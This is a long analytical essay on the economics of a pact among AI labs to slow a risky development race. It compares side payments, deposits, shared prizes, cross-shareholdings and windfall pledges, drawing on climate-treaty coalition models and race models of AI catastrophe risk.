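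Now suppose there are only four countries, and pollution harms one of them five times as much as it harms each of the others. In a treaty of all four, each country cuts 8 units, for a total of 32, at a cost of 32 to each. The vulnerable country gets 5 × 32 − 32 = 128. Each of the others gets 32 − 32 = 0, when it could get 21.5 by leaving. But the vulnerable country can pay each of them 21.5 and still have 63.5, which is 6 more than the 57.5 it would get by leaving. If all four were like the three less vulnerable countries, the treaty would yield 32 in total, less than the 38 needed to give each country what it could get by leaving, so no payments could keep all four in.

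Differences between countries help a treaty keep all its members because the country that gains most can pay those that gain least to cooperate. Among AI developers, the payer would be one that takes the danger very seriously or would lose a lot if the others sped up. It would pay developers that doubt the danger but would lose fairly little by slowing down.

Differences in cost help for another reason. Colmer gave the seven countries different costs of cutting pollution, keeping the average at 100, and widened the gap between each country and the next from 1 to 30. With optimal payments, the best stable treaty achieved 24 percent of the possible gain at the smallest gap and 46 percent at the largest. Without payments, its share fell from 9 percent to 2 percent as the gap widened. The treaty never had more than three members with or without payments, but payments could keep the countries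 that cut pollution most cheaply. Without them, only the two countries with the highest costs stayed together, and they cut very little.

Colmer's results also show that differences between countries weaken a treaty without side payments. In the treaty of three identical countries, staying and leaving are worth exactly the same to each, so even a tiny difference makes one of them leave. That is why the treaty without payments drops from 24 percent to 9 percent as soon as the countries are no longer identical.

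### How far payments went in climate-treaty models

The 2006 simulation by Carraro, Eyckmans and Finus divides the world into six regions. Eyckmans and Finus report that the largest treaties to hold under optimal sharing had four members. Larger treaties failed because each additional member makes being outside more attractive. Outsiders also offset part of the members' emission cuts, because they emit more as those cuts make pollution less pressing.

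AI labs might not undo one another's restraint in this way. In Gan's baseline, when one lab slows down sharply, its rivals slow down somewhat too. This response depends on how large the commercial prize is compared with the value a lab keeps whether or not it wins. If the prize is smaller than in the baseline, rivals respond to a small slowdown by speeding up and offset part of the lab's effort, as polluting countries do.

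A later simulation showed a similar limit on how strict a treaty can be. In *Incentives and Stability of International Climate Coalitions*, Bosetti, Carraro and colleagues looked for treaties that could keep greenhouse gases below a given concentration. Countries would choose to stay below 550 parts per million only if all of them joined, and then only under particular assumptions. Even with payments, that treaty failed the stability test. Smaller treaties passed, but they could hold concentrations only to about 600 parts per million, and they collapsed under stricter targets. The three AI labs face the same trade-off between the strict pact and the looser one.

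Payments can also attract members that contribute very little. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018), in *International Environmental Agreements*, studied two types of countries that differ in how badly pollution harms them. In their model, damage rises with the square of total emissions, so each extra tonne does more harm than the one before. Payments enlarged the treaties, and the effect was greater when the two types differed more. But the new members all came from the type that suffers less. No stable treaty included more than two of the countries that suffer most, because each preferred to let the others pay. Emissions hardly fell, and the gain in welfare was very small.

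An AI pact could grow the same way. Two worried frontier labs might pay a dozen smaller developers to sign, while the labs whose speed matters most stay outside. The number of signatories would then be a poor measure of how much the pact slows the industry, so anyone funding one should first check which members would race without it.

All these models assume that parties care only about their own payoffs. Rogna and Vogt (2020), in *Coalition Formation with Optimal Transfers when Players are Heterogeneous and Inequality Averse*, assumed that they also dislike inequality. A player in their model loses satisfaction when others have more than it does, and usually loses less when it has more than others. Their game has twelve players and uses data from RICE, a model of the world economy and climate that divides the world into regions. They chose payments that maximize the members' combined satisfaction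 while keeping members from leaving.

Large treaties became possible when players had a strong but not extreme dislike of having less than others, and at one level of dislike a treaty of nine players was stable. Beyond a certain point, a stronger dislike made stable treaties smaller and rarer again. The payments went mostly from strong players to weak ones. Rogna and Vogt found that several other rules that also favoured the weak stabilised fewer treaties, so generosity to weaker members was not enough by itself.

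For players like these, how the surplus is divided does affect whether a pact holds. A payment to one member changes how the others feel about their own shares, so comparing total payoff with total claims is no longer enough to tell whether the pact will hold. In an updated version of the work, *Coalition Formation with Cooperation-Enhancing Transfers When Players Are Heterogeneous and Inequality-Averse*, Rogna and Vogt (2025) add that people in experiments also return favours and punish slights. They leave this behaviour out of their model because including both motives would make it too hard to solve.

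Much of this may not apply to companies. Rogna and Vogt argue that governments may dislike inequality because their voters do, and they cite evidence that climate negotiators care about fairness. Shareholders have no obvious reason of this kind to accept a lower return so that a rival can earn more. A chief executive might still refuse to pay a competitor on terms that look unfair, even if the company would profit.

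### The test applied to three AI labs

The test can be run on a pact among the three labs using the leaving payoffs calculated earlier from Gan's formula. All amounts are multiples of *B*, the value a lab keeps whether or not it wins the prize.

| Pact | Response to a departure | Total payoff in the pact | Sum of leaving payoffs | Surplus or shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict common rule | The others keep to the old terms | 4.75*B* | at least 8.0*B* | shortfall of at least 3.3*B* |
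| Strict common rule | The others re-optimise as a pair | 4.75*B* | 4.1*B* | surplus of 0.6*B* |
| Strict common rule | All race | 4.75*B* | 1.4*B* | surplus of 3.3*B* |
| Looser rule, at most 12 months' delay | The others keep to the old terms | 2.94*B* | 3.15*B* | shortfall of 0.2*B* |

Both pacts fail if the others would keep to the old terms after a member leaves. A lab that leaves any such pact can go on holding back exactly as before and, since nobody reacts, get what it got as a member. Its payoff from leaving is therefore at least its payoff in the pact. Summed over all members, the payoffs from leaving are at least as large as the pact's total payoff, and larger if even one member would gain by leaving. In that case, no payments among the members can keep everyone in, however much the members differ.

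The example in the first section had this flaw. The developer that doubted the danger needed a payment of 3 to stay, but neither of the other two could afford to contribute because each would have gained 1 by leaving. In the example of A, B and C, however, B and C can pay A because they would lose by leaving. At least some members must stand to lose by leaving before they can afford to pay the rest. They could lose because the remaining labs would speed up, because they would forfeit a deposit, or because they would no longer have access to something that only members receive.

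If the other two labs re-optimise as a pair when one leaves, which is the most likely response, the strict pact passes with 0.6*B* to spare. Gan's three labs are identical, so they would stay without any payments. If one had a better chance of winning alone, the other two would still need about 1.38*B* each to stay, leaving roughly 2.0*B* for the third, compared with 1.59*B* under an equal split. Payments could therefore keep a lab in the pact even if it would get up to a quarter more than an equal share by leaving. This estimate is rough, because a lab in a stronger position would also change what the other two could earn, both inside and outside the pact.

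The surplus depends heavily on how dangerous the race is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the surplus is close to zero, and the labs would have almost nothing to offer a member that was more tempted than the rest to leave. The developers most likely to need paying are those that think the risk is low, and if they are right, the pact has little money to pay them.

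### Money from outside the pact

Now suppose lab A's payoff from leaving rises from 42 to 55. The three labs then need 55 + 33 + 35 = 123 to stay, but the pact still yields only 120. After B and C get the 33 and 35 they need, at most 52 is left for A, so no division keeps all three in the pact. An outside payer could keep the pact together by adding 3, as long as A receives the money only while it stays. A deposit of 3 that A forfeits by leaving would also work, without outside money, because it lowers A's payoff from leaving to 52.

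In general, the smallest subsidy that can hold a failing pact together is the sum of what each member would get by leaving, minus the pact's total payoff. The subsidy is worth paying if the payer values the pact at more than that. A government or a foundation might contribute, and so might a developer outside the pact, because it benefits from the members' restraint. Carraro, Eyckmans and Finus considered both payments among the members of climate treaties and money from outside, and concluded that suitable transfers could induce almost all countries to sign.

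For the strict pact among the AI labs, the subsidy would have to be at least 3.3*B* if the others kept to the old terms after one left. The three labs and the prize are worth 6*B* in Gan's model, so the subsidy would be more than half the value of the industry. If the industry were worth $6 trillion, the subsidy would be about $3.3 trillion in present value. Only governments could pay that much. They might have good reason to, since the labs' payoffs don't include the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, but they could probably get the same restraint far more cheaply by making the common rule a law.

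The looser pact needs only about 0.2*B*, or $200 billion on the same assumption. It costs about a fifteenth as much as the strict pact and lowers the chance of catastrophe by 28 percentage points, compared with 69 for the strict pact. An outside payer with limited funds would do best to start with modest limits on speed, though the pact it subsidised would still carry nearly even odds of catastrophe.

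Outside money also gives members more reason to exaggerate what they could get by leaving. If A could get only 42 by leaving, B and C can keep it in without help. But if a government has said it will cover any shortfall, A can claim that it would get 55, and B and C have no reason to contradict it, because the subsidy spares them from paying. The government would need its own estimate of what each lab could earn alone, but the labs that want the money hold much of the evidence, such as unreleased models and plans for computing power.

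## Sharing profits, revenue or equity among rivals

A prize-sharing rule, under which the winner of the race gives the others part of its winnings, makes leaving a pact less attractive only if the rule still binds a developer that has left.

Suppose three labs compete for a prize worth 90. If all three hold back, each has a one-third chance of winning and an expected payoff of 30. A lab that leaves the pact and speeds up has a 90 percent chance of winning and an expected payoff of 81. These figures ignore the danger of racing.

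| Rule | What a lab expects if it stays | What it expects if it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 30 | 81 |
| Equal shares, forfeited on leaving | 30 | 81 |
| Equal shares that survive exit | 30 | 30 |

Suppose three labs compete for a prize worth 90 and agree to share it equally. If a lab forfeits its share by leaving the pact, the agreement only divides the pact's gains. Each member trades a one-third chance of 90 for a certain 30, but a lab that leaves can still compete for the full 90. If the agreement still binds a lab that leaves, that lab gets 30 however fast it develops AI, because it must hand over 60 if it wins and still receives 30 if it loses. This lowers the payoff from leaving, so the agreement can help even when the labs are identical, unlike payments made only among members.

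### A race in which the danger cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) derives how much the winner must give up in a race between two players who are close to deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every human cognitive task. The paper first appeared in December 2025, and Tan revised it in May 2026.

The player that deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower. Deployment costs the leader *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and yields an asset worth *V*, of which the follower receives a share *S*. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each player *D*. The expected payoffs are

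leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines. A player who believes that its rival is about to deploy will bear that cost whether it leads or follows, so the cost drops out of the comparison. Leading becomes better than following once *V* reaches

*I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*).

This trigger value does not contain *D*, so a worse catastrophe does nothing to delay deployment. Someone who cared about both players would count the catastrophe twice and wait until *V* reached (*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. The two values are equal when the loser's share is

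*S*\* = (1 − *π*)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*).

Take *I* = 10, *D* = 100 and *π* = 0.5. If the winner keeps everything, a player deploys as soon as the asset is worth 20. At that value, the leader's expected payoff is 10 − 50 − 10 = −50. It deploys anyway because its expected payoff from following would also be −50. The leader doesn't break even until the asset is worth 120, and Tan calls the range from 20 to 120 the "suicide region". The two players together don't break even until the asset is worth 220.

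The formula gives *S*\* = 50/110, or about 0.45, which raises the trigger from 20 to 220. At a trigger of 220, the asset is worth 110 after allowing for the chance of failure. The leader receives 60, enough to cover its expected loss of 50 from a catastrophe and its investment of 10. The follower receives 50, which covers its own expected loss. Both break even, so neither gains by moving earlier.

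| Loser's share | Asset value that triggers deployment | Asset value at which the leader breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 120 |
| 0.20 | 33 | 150 |
| 0.40 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.4545 (*S*\*) | 220 | 220 |
| 0.495 | 2,020 | 238 |

A small share achieves little. Giving the loser a fifth of the asset raises the trigger only from 20 to 33, but when the split is already close to equal, giving the loser another four percentage points multiplies the trigger by nine.

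### What Tan's threshold takes for granted

That sensitivity matters because nobody knows *D*. If *D* is really 1,000, the right share is 0.495, and a contract that sets it at 0.45 lets the winner deploy at about a tenth of the proper value. Tan accepts that neither *D* nor *π* is observable and recommends erring towards a larger share, since waiting too long only postpones the benefits. For large catastrophes, the formula therefore gives something close to an equal split.

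*S*\* also rises when deployment costs are small. By the time a lab has a model ready, it has already spent most of the money. If it has only 1 of the 10 left to spend, *S*\* rises to 0.495 again. With three players instead of two, the same reasoning gives each loser 31 percent and the winner 38 percent.

The players in Tan's model also agree on how safe each system is. Suppose instead that a lab gives its own system a 60 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 percent. Letting the rival go first would add 20 to the lab's expected loss from a catastrophe, more than the 10 it would cost to deploy, so the lab will deploy at any asset value, even under an equal split. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium" and cites Amodei, Musk and Altman as leaders who have justified competing on such grounds. If they really believe their own company is safer, sharing the money will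 not be enough to slow them down.

The prize must also be divisible. Tan is writing about governments, and part of what the winner gains is military and political dominance, which it can't hand over the way it can hand over money. A winner that powerful could also refuse to pay. So sharing the prize suits companies in a working legal system better than the United States and China.

The danger cancels out only because each player assumes its rival will deploy. If both waited, neither would lose anything. Fudenberg and Koh find the opposite of Tan's result when firms can watch and respond to each other: they slow down when the danger is high. In Gan's model, too, a lab that speeds up increases the danger it faces, so it still has some reason to hold back. Tan's result therefore applies best to the last stage of a race, when a rival is about to deploy.

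### When each waits for the other

An exactly equal split creates a different problem, because the leader and follower receive the same amount but only the leader pays for deployment. If the asset in the example is worth 300, the follower expects 75 − 50 = 25 and the leader only 15. Both want deployment to happen, but each would prefer that the other do it. They could therefore leave a system unused even though deploying it would bring them a joint gain of 40.

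The players can avoid this by splitting the cost of deployment as well as the proceeds. Each then gets half of the joint payoff, whoever deploys. At an asset value of 300, that is 20 each. Neither gains from deployment when the asset is worth less than 220, and neither gains by waiting for the other to deploy when it is worth more. The contract doesn't need to state a value for *D*, although the players still have to judge the danger when they decide whether to deploy. Under this arrangement they share profit, whereas under Tan's formula they share revenue.

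### A prize that speed cannot win

Gan's model of three labs illustrates how much prize sharing could slow a race. In one case, a lottery decides who gets the prize, so each lab has a one-third chance whenever it arrives. For a lab that cares only about its expected payoff, this is the same as a guaranteed third of the prize. The labs then choose to put 0.33 percent of their computing power into capability research instead of 50 percent, and the prize arrives after 55 months instead of 18. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 12 percent without any agreement on speed, and a common rule on speed would lower it to 6 percent.

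So ending the contest closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and a common rule, or 63 of 69 percentage points. But Gan warns that this figure depends on which of the two causes of racing is removed first. The other cause is that each lab ignores the danger it creates for its rivals. If labs first took that danger into account, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 33 percent, and ending the contest would then close only 39 percent of the original gap. The average over the two orders is 65 percent.

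Prize sharing also does less if the race is less dangerous. When full speed carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, ending the contest lowers that chance to about 10 percent, while a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent. Ending the contest therefore closes 69 percent of the gap between 25 and 3.8 percent if it is the first step, 20 percent if it is the second, and 44 percent on average.

The labs' shares of the prize need not be equal, as long as the contract fixes them in advance. In Gan's payoff formula, a lab guaranteed 60 percent of the prize chooses the same research share as one guaranteed 20 percent, because neither can increase its portion by arriving sooner. A leading lab could therefore keep a larger portion to reflect its current odds. The contract would fail if it based the portions on market position at a later date, since the labs would race to improve their position before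 then.

Developers that have not signed restore part of the incentive to race. Suppose a fourth lab, level with the other three, stays outside. A member that speeds up can still take the prize from the outsider, but it keeps only a third of what the members gain. In Gan's contest, this cuts the reward for a small head start to a ninth of what it would be without sharing. A sharing rule among American labs could therefore remove most of their reason to race one another, even with a close Chinese competitor, though it would not slow that competitor.

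### What a leaver would still gain

The same payoff formula also applies to a pact whose members have permanently fixed their shares of the prize. Without prize sharing, a lab gains at least 1.09*B* by leaving the strict common rule while the others keep to the old terms, as calculated earlier.

If each lab keeps a fixed third of the prize even after leaving the pact, the value it can expect at the end is 2*B* at any speed. The leaver's best research share is 0.33 percent, whatever the others do. It arrives in month 55 instead of month 69, and survival falls from 94.2 to 92.1 percent. Its payoff is about 1.61*B*, against 1.59*B* for staying, and the gain of about 0.02*B* comes entirely from waiting less. If it raised its research share to 7.7 percent, as in the earlier calculation, it would get only 1.44*B*, less than if it had stayed.

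The labs could also share half of the prize equally and let the winner keep the rest. The winner would end up with two thirds of the prize and each loser with a sixth.

| Part of the prize that the labs share equally | Chance of catastrophe without a pact on speed | Gain from leaving the strict pact if the others don't react |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | at least 1.09*B* |
| Half | 49% | at least 0.5*B* |
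| All | 12% | about 0.02*B* |

Full sharing provides nearly all of the pact's benefit. If all three labs abandoned the limit on research but kept sharing the prize, each would still get about 1.54*B*, compared with 0.48*B* in an ordinary race. A deposit slightly above 0.02*B* (about $20 billion in an industry worth $6 trillion) would deter each lab from leaving. In the lower-risk case, fixed shares cut the gain from leaving from about 0.16*B* to 0.03*B*.

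These results assume that a lab that leaves the pact actually pays. They also assume that the labs can define the prize, which in practice means choosing something to measure.

### Profits, revenue or shares in each other

A profit share is based on what remains after costs, and a revenue share is based on sales. Equity, or part ownership, gives its holder a claim on everything the company will earn. All three reduce the reward for winning, but they affect ordinary business decisions differently. The table below shows what a lab would gain from three projects if three labs shared equally.

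| Project | No sharing | Equal revenue shares | Equal profit shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| An improvement that costs 10 and brings in 24 of new sales | +14 | −2 | +4.7 |
| A sprint that costs 30 and takes 60 of sales from the other two | +30 | −30 | −10 |
| Safety work that costs 10 and brings in no sales | −10 | −10 | −3.3 |

Both kinds of sharing stop the sprint, because the labs as a group lose 30 from it. But revenue sharing also stops the useful improvement, because the lab pays the whole cost and keeps only a third of the sales. Profit sharing doesn't stop the improvement, and in effect the other labs pay two thirds of the cost of safety work. They would also pay two thirds of the cost of waste, so a lab that spends 30 on bonuses or a grander office gives up only 10 of its own profit. Staff also have less reason to work hard when two thirds of the resulting profit goes to competitors.

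Profit is also easy to manipulate, and misleading even when nobody manipulates it. Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 but reported a loss of about $80 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The loss arose because a rise in the value of its shares forced it to revalue notes that investors could convert into shares. Under a contract based on reported profit, Anthropic would have owed its rivals nothing for those six months. A workable contract would need its own definition of profit, and in particular a rule for what counts as a fair price when a lab buys computing power from its parent company or a shareholder.

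Sales are harder to hide, but the parties must still agree which sales count. Google can include a model in its search engine or office software without charging for it separately. Anthropic got about 44 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 through cloud marketplaces, where customers buy its models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft (Lichtenberg 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). The cloud company keeps a fee on each sale, so a contract would have to specify whether Anthropic shares the price before or after the fee is deducted.

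OpenAI already shares revenue with Microsoft, which sells models of its own. Microsoft took in $24.1 billion from its agreements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported (陆, 2026, *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*). That sum includes both Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue and OpenAI's payments for services, and analysts want to know how much comes from each. Rivals that relied on such payments to enforce restraint would need the same breakdown.

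Equity avoids many of these disputes, because a share rises in value as soon as investors expect the company to win, however its accountants describe the winnings. If each of three labs owns a fraction *s* of each of the others, its expected part of the prize is

Π × (*s* + (1 − 3*s*)*p*),

where Π is the prize and *p* is its own chance of winning. Cross-holdings of a sixth remove half of the reward for speed, and cross-holdings of a third remove all of it. But shares are easy to sell. A lab that planned to leave could first sell its stakes in the others at a price that still assumed the pact would hold, so the labs would have to forbid such sales. Equity is also a blunt instrument for a company like Google, where a shareholder buys a claim on advertising along with the AI business.

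### Who already owns parts of the frontier labs

Large technology companies have bought substantial stakes in labs that compete with them. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, Amazon held 14.6 percent of the company, worth about $161 billion at the offer price, and Google held 13.4 percent, worth about $147 billion. According to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), Google and Nvidia each committed $10 billion to buy new shares alongside the offering, and Microsoft also took part.

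Some of these investors also own part of OpenAI. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced investments of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. Amazon's investment gave it roughly 5 percent of OpenAI, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, which relays a Financial Times report. Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* puts Microsoft's stake at 27 percent, though new investment may have diluted it.

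*Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) describes such stakes as hedges on the investors' own AI work. A hedge slightly reduces the pressure to race, because Google loses less if Anthropic beats it. But suppose Google wins more of the prize by moving faster, half at Anthropic's expense and half at OpenAI's. For each dollar Google gains, its stake in Anthropic loses less than 7 cents, so Google keeps about 93 percent of the reward for speed.

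Google's stake in Anthropic does even less to slow Anthropic. Selling shares to Google reduces the other shareholders' portion of every part of Anthropic's value by the same proportion, so the speed that is best for them stays the same. Anthropic would have less reason to race only if it also owned part of Google. At present, technology companies own stakes in the labs, but the labs don't own stakes in the technology companies.

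### Whether shared owners slow a race

Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia each own part of both OpenAI and Anthropic, which gives them a reason to dislike a costly race between the two. When one lab takes customers from the other, a common owner's loss on one stake offsets some of its gain on the other. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that minority stakes "quietly align incentives" and calls for antitrust enforcement to stop it. The article treats this alignment as a harm to competition, but supporters of a safety pact would want it.

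The same investors also earn money by supplying the developers they fund. Anthropic has committed at least $121.3 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon for computing power over the next seven to ten years, "regardless of actual usage". A slowdown would not reduce those payments, but it could reduce later orders. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI provided $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue, about 11 percent of the total, in the quarter to September 2026. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, which reward growth rather than restraint.

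AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* argues that when a technology could cause a catastrophe, ties between competitors help by slowing progress, while ties between suppliers and their customers do harm by speeding it up. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have both kinds of tie to the labs. The supply contracts probably matter more, because they bring in revenue now and grow with the labs' demand.

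Ordinary shareholders who own a little of everything are in a similar position. They don't mind which lab wins, but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) estimates that about 40 percent of the stock market depends on enthusiasm for AI. A pact that slowed every lab could cost these investors a lot at once. They would favour it only if they thought AI was dangerous enough to threaten the rest of their wealth.

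Little evidence so far suggests that the stakes have made the companies race less hard. Amazon and Google still sell their own models in competition with Anthropic's. By Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's share prospectus, the company declined to slow down by itself and argued that it would lose to rivals if it did not achieve AI that improves itself. This is only weak evidence that the stakes have no effect, because nobody can observe how hard the companies would have raced without them.

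Better evidence comes from drug development, where start-ups race for patents. Taylor, Li and Liu (2023), in *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency*, studied 1,045 drug projects in early human trials at 481 American start-ups. Knowledge at Wharton reports that 39 percent of the start-ups shared a venture capital investor with a close competitor. When one start-up pulled ahead, shared investors tended to hold back the other's project, withhold money from it and direct that start-up to different work. For example, the venture capital firm NEA backed both Rhythm Pharmaceuticals and Intarcia, which were developing obesity drugs. After Rhythm advanced to the next stage of trials, NEA stopped funding Intarcia, which abandoned its obesity drug and turned to diabetes.

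Shared owners can therefore make a race less intense, but in these cases they did so by stopping the laggard rather than slowing the leader. That might still help with AI. In Gan's model, going from three labs to two lowers the share of computing power they put into research from 50 to 11 percent, and the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 percent. However, the drug investors had influence over the companies they funded, and the effect was stronger where their stakes were larger. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes. They can influence Anthropic mainly through the supply of money and computing power, but Anthropic already had $131 billion in hand when it filed its prospectus.

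## Pledging windfall profits to outside causes

Developers that don't want to enrich their rivals could promise part of the prize to charity instead. In a windfall pledge, a developer commits in advance to giving away a set share of any extremely large AI profits. Like prize sharing, this makes winning less valuable, but the money goes outside the industry.

### The Windfall Clause

The best-known design comes from *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), which took its name from a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A company that signs must donate part of its profits once they reach a certain share of gross world product, the combined output of all the world's economies. O'Keefe and colleagues treat profits above 1 percent of gross world product as a windfall, and their illustrative schedule works like income-tax brackets.

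| Annual profit as a share of gross world product | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In one example, a company makes a $5 trillion profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 percent of the next $2.4 trillion and 20 percent of the remaining $2.3 trillion. The total is $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit.

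The schedule takes almost nothing from smaller profits. Suppose world output is $120 trillion and the company that wins the AI race makes $300 billion a year in profit. It owes 1 percent of its profit above $120 billion, or $1.8 billion. A company could therefore dominate the AI market while giving up only 0.6 percent of its profit.

O'Keefe and colleagues designed the clause to distribute the benefits of AI, not to hold a safety pact together. They wanted to support people who lose their jobs to AI, reduce inequality, smooth the economic transition and give companies a way to prove their good intentions. Companies would gain goodwill, recruit more easily and run less risk that a government would seize or heavily tax their profits. The clause was also meant to ensure that a company is always better off earning more and that signatories are not at a disadvantage against competitors. These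 goals conflict with those of a pact, which needs a pledge large enough to make winning less attractive.

The legal argument also depends on the pledge having a low expected cost when a company makes it. Directors of an American company must act in its best interests. In Delaware, the legal home of many large corporations, courts usually defer to a board that expects a donation to help the business. But they require the gift to be reasonable in size, and they use the limit on tax-deductible donations, 10 percent of a company's taxable income, as a guide. A windfall payment could exceed that limit. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should look at the expected cost on the day of signing, as it would with stock options. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, the year investors valued the company at $100 million, and he later made $5.3 billion from them before tax.

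To estimate that expected cost, they assume a 1 percent chance that the company will owe $488 billion every year from 2060 onwards. Discounted at 10 percent a year, the expected cost is $649 million today, somewhat more than the largest American corporate donor gave in 2015. But the same formula gives about $170 billion for a 10 percent chance of payments starting in ten years. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O’Keefe* (2020), O'Keefe agreed that companies become less likely to sign each year, because the expected cost rises as a windfall gets closer. For the same reason, the argument that directors may sign is weaker for today's frontier labs than it was in 2020.

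### What AI companies have pledged since

OpenAI once had a similar rule. When it created a for-profit company in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, which would have left them with no financial reason to seek profits beyond that point. It dropped the cap when it reorganised in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*. Investors now hold ordinary shares with no upper limit on their gains, as OpenAI's *Our structure* explains. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation received 26 percent of the company and a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

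The OpenAI Foundation held shares and share rights worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, but its grants that year totaled only about $41 million, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It has since sped up its grantmaking, approving $1 billion in eight months, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports.

In October 2026 Anthropic also chose to promise at least 5 percent of its shares to a public-benefit fund, Rao (2026) reports in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*. It put in 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion shortly after its stock-market listing, according to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show*. Anthropic also matches its employees' donations at up to three to one.

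The company's seven founders pledged much more in January 2026, when they promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Fortune (2026) linked the pledge to Amodei's warning that extreme concentration of wealth could "break society". In *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, Sataua (2026) estimated that the pledge was worth nearly $80 billion in October. A month later, the listing had raised that to $112 billion. But Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic's prospectus describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable.

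These gifts probably do little to slow the race. Giving away 5 percent of the shares, like selling shares to Google, doesn't change which speed of development is best for Anthropic's other shareholders. None of the pledges depends on rivals making one too. Anthropic looks to governments to handle extreme disruption. Its policy proposals, published in June, list basic income, sovereign wealth funds and schemes for sharing equity as possible responses to unprecedented unemployment, according to Fortune (2026).

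### A race in which safety costs speed

Working out whether a larger pledge could make a race safer requires a model of the race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) provides one. Each of *n* developers has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the developer with the highest score wins. The winner's system is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves everyone with a payoff of 0.

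If the system is safe, the winner gets 1 and every other developer gets 1 − *e*. The number *e*, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, measures how much a developer minds losing. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning would then be worth *s* − Δ to the runner-up, and losing would be worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the runner-up has no reason to overtake if *s* is at most Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if its lead is at least *e*. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of 0.6 and runs a 40 percent risk of disaster.

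Now take two developers with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 0.5. Averaged over all the leads they might have, safety comes to

1 − *e*/2 + *e*²/12 = 0.77,

so the chance of disaster is 23 percent. Each developer wins half the time and gets half as much when it loses, so its expected payoff is 0.77 × (½ + ½ × 0.5), or about 0.58.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing less can make developers safer. If each of these developers knew only its own capability, the chance of disaster would be 19 percent. If neither knew even that, both would choose full safety. A developer that can't see how close its rival is gains less, on average, from a given reduction in safety. Outside evaluators could therefore increase the danger by telling members of a pact how far ahead each of them is, unless the evaluators can also enforce a safety standard.

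### How a pledge changes the race

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge to this model, under which the winner gives away a share *τ* of the prize. The paper also defines donation enmity, written here as *d*, which measures how little a developer values the causes that receive the money. At *d* = 0, a developer values a donated dollar as much as one it keeps, and at *d* = 1 the donation is worth nothing to it.

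The winner of a safe race then gets 1 − *τd*. A loser also benefits from the donation, and the pledge leaves less for the winner to keep. The effect on the race is the same as if enmity had fallen from *e* to

*e* × (1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*).

This is the effective enmity. If the developers pledge half the prize and *d* is 0.2, it falls from 0.5 to 0.28, and the chance of disaster falls from 23 to 13 percent. If they pledge everything, the effective enmity falls to zero because winner and loser both get 1 − *d*. Nobody then gains by cutting corners, so the race is completely safe.

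A developer benefits from the clause if the added safety is worth more to it than the money. Without a clause, its expected payoff is 0.58. With a full pledge, it gets 1 − *d*, so it should accept if *d* is at most about 0.42.

| Donation enmity | Payoff with no pledge | Payoff if the winner gives half | Payoff if the winner gives everything |
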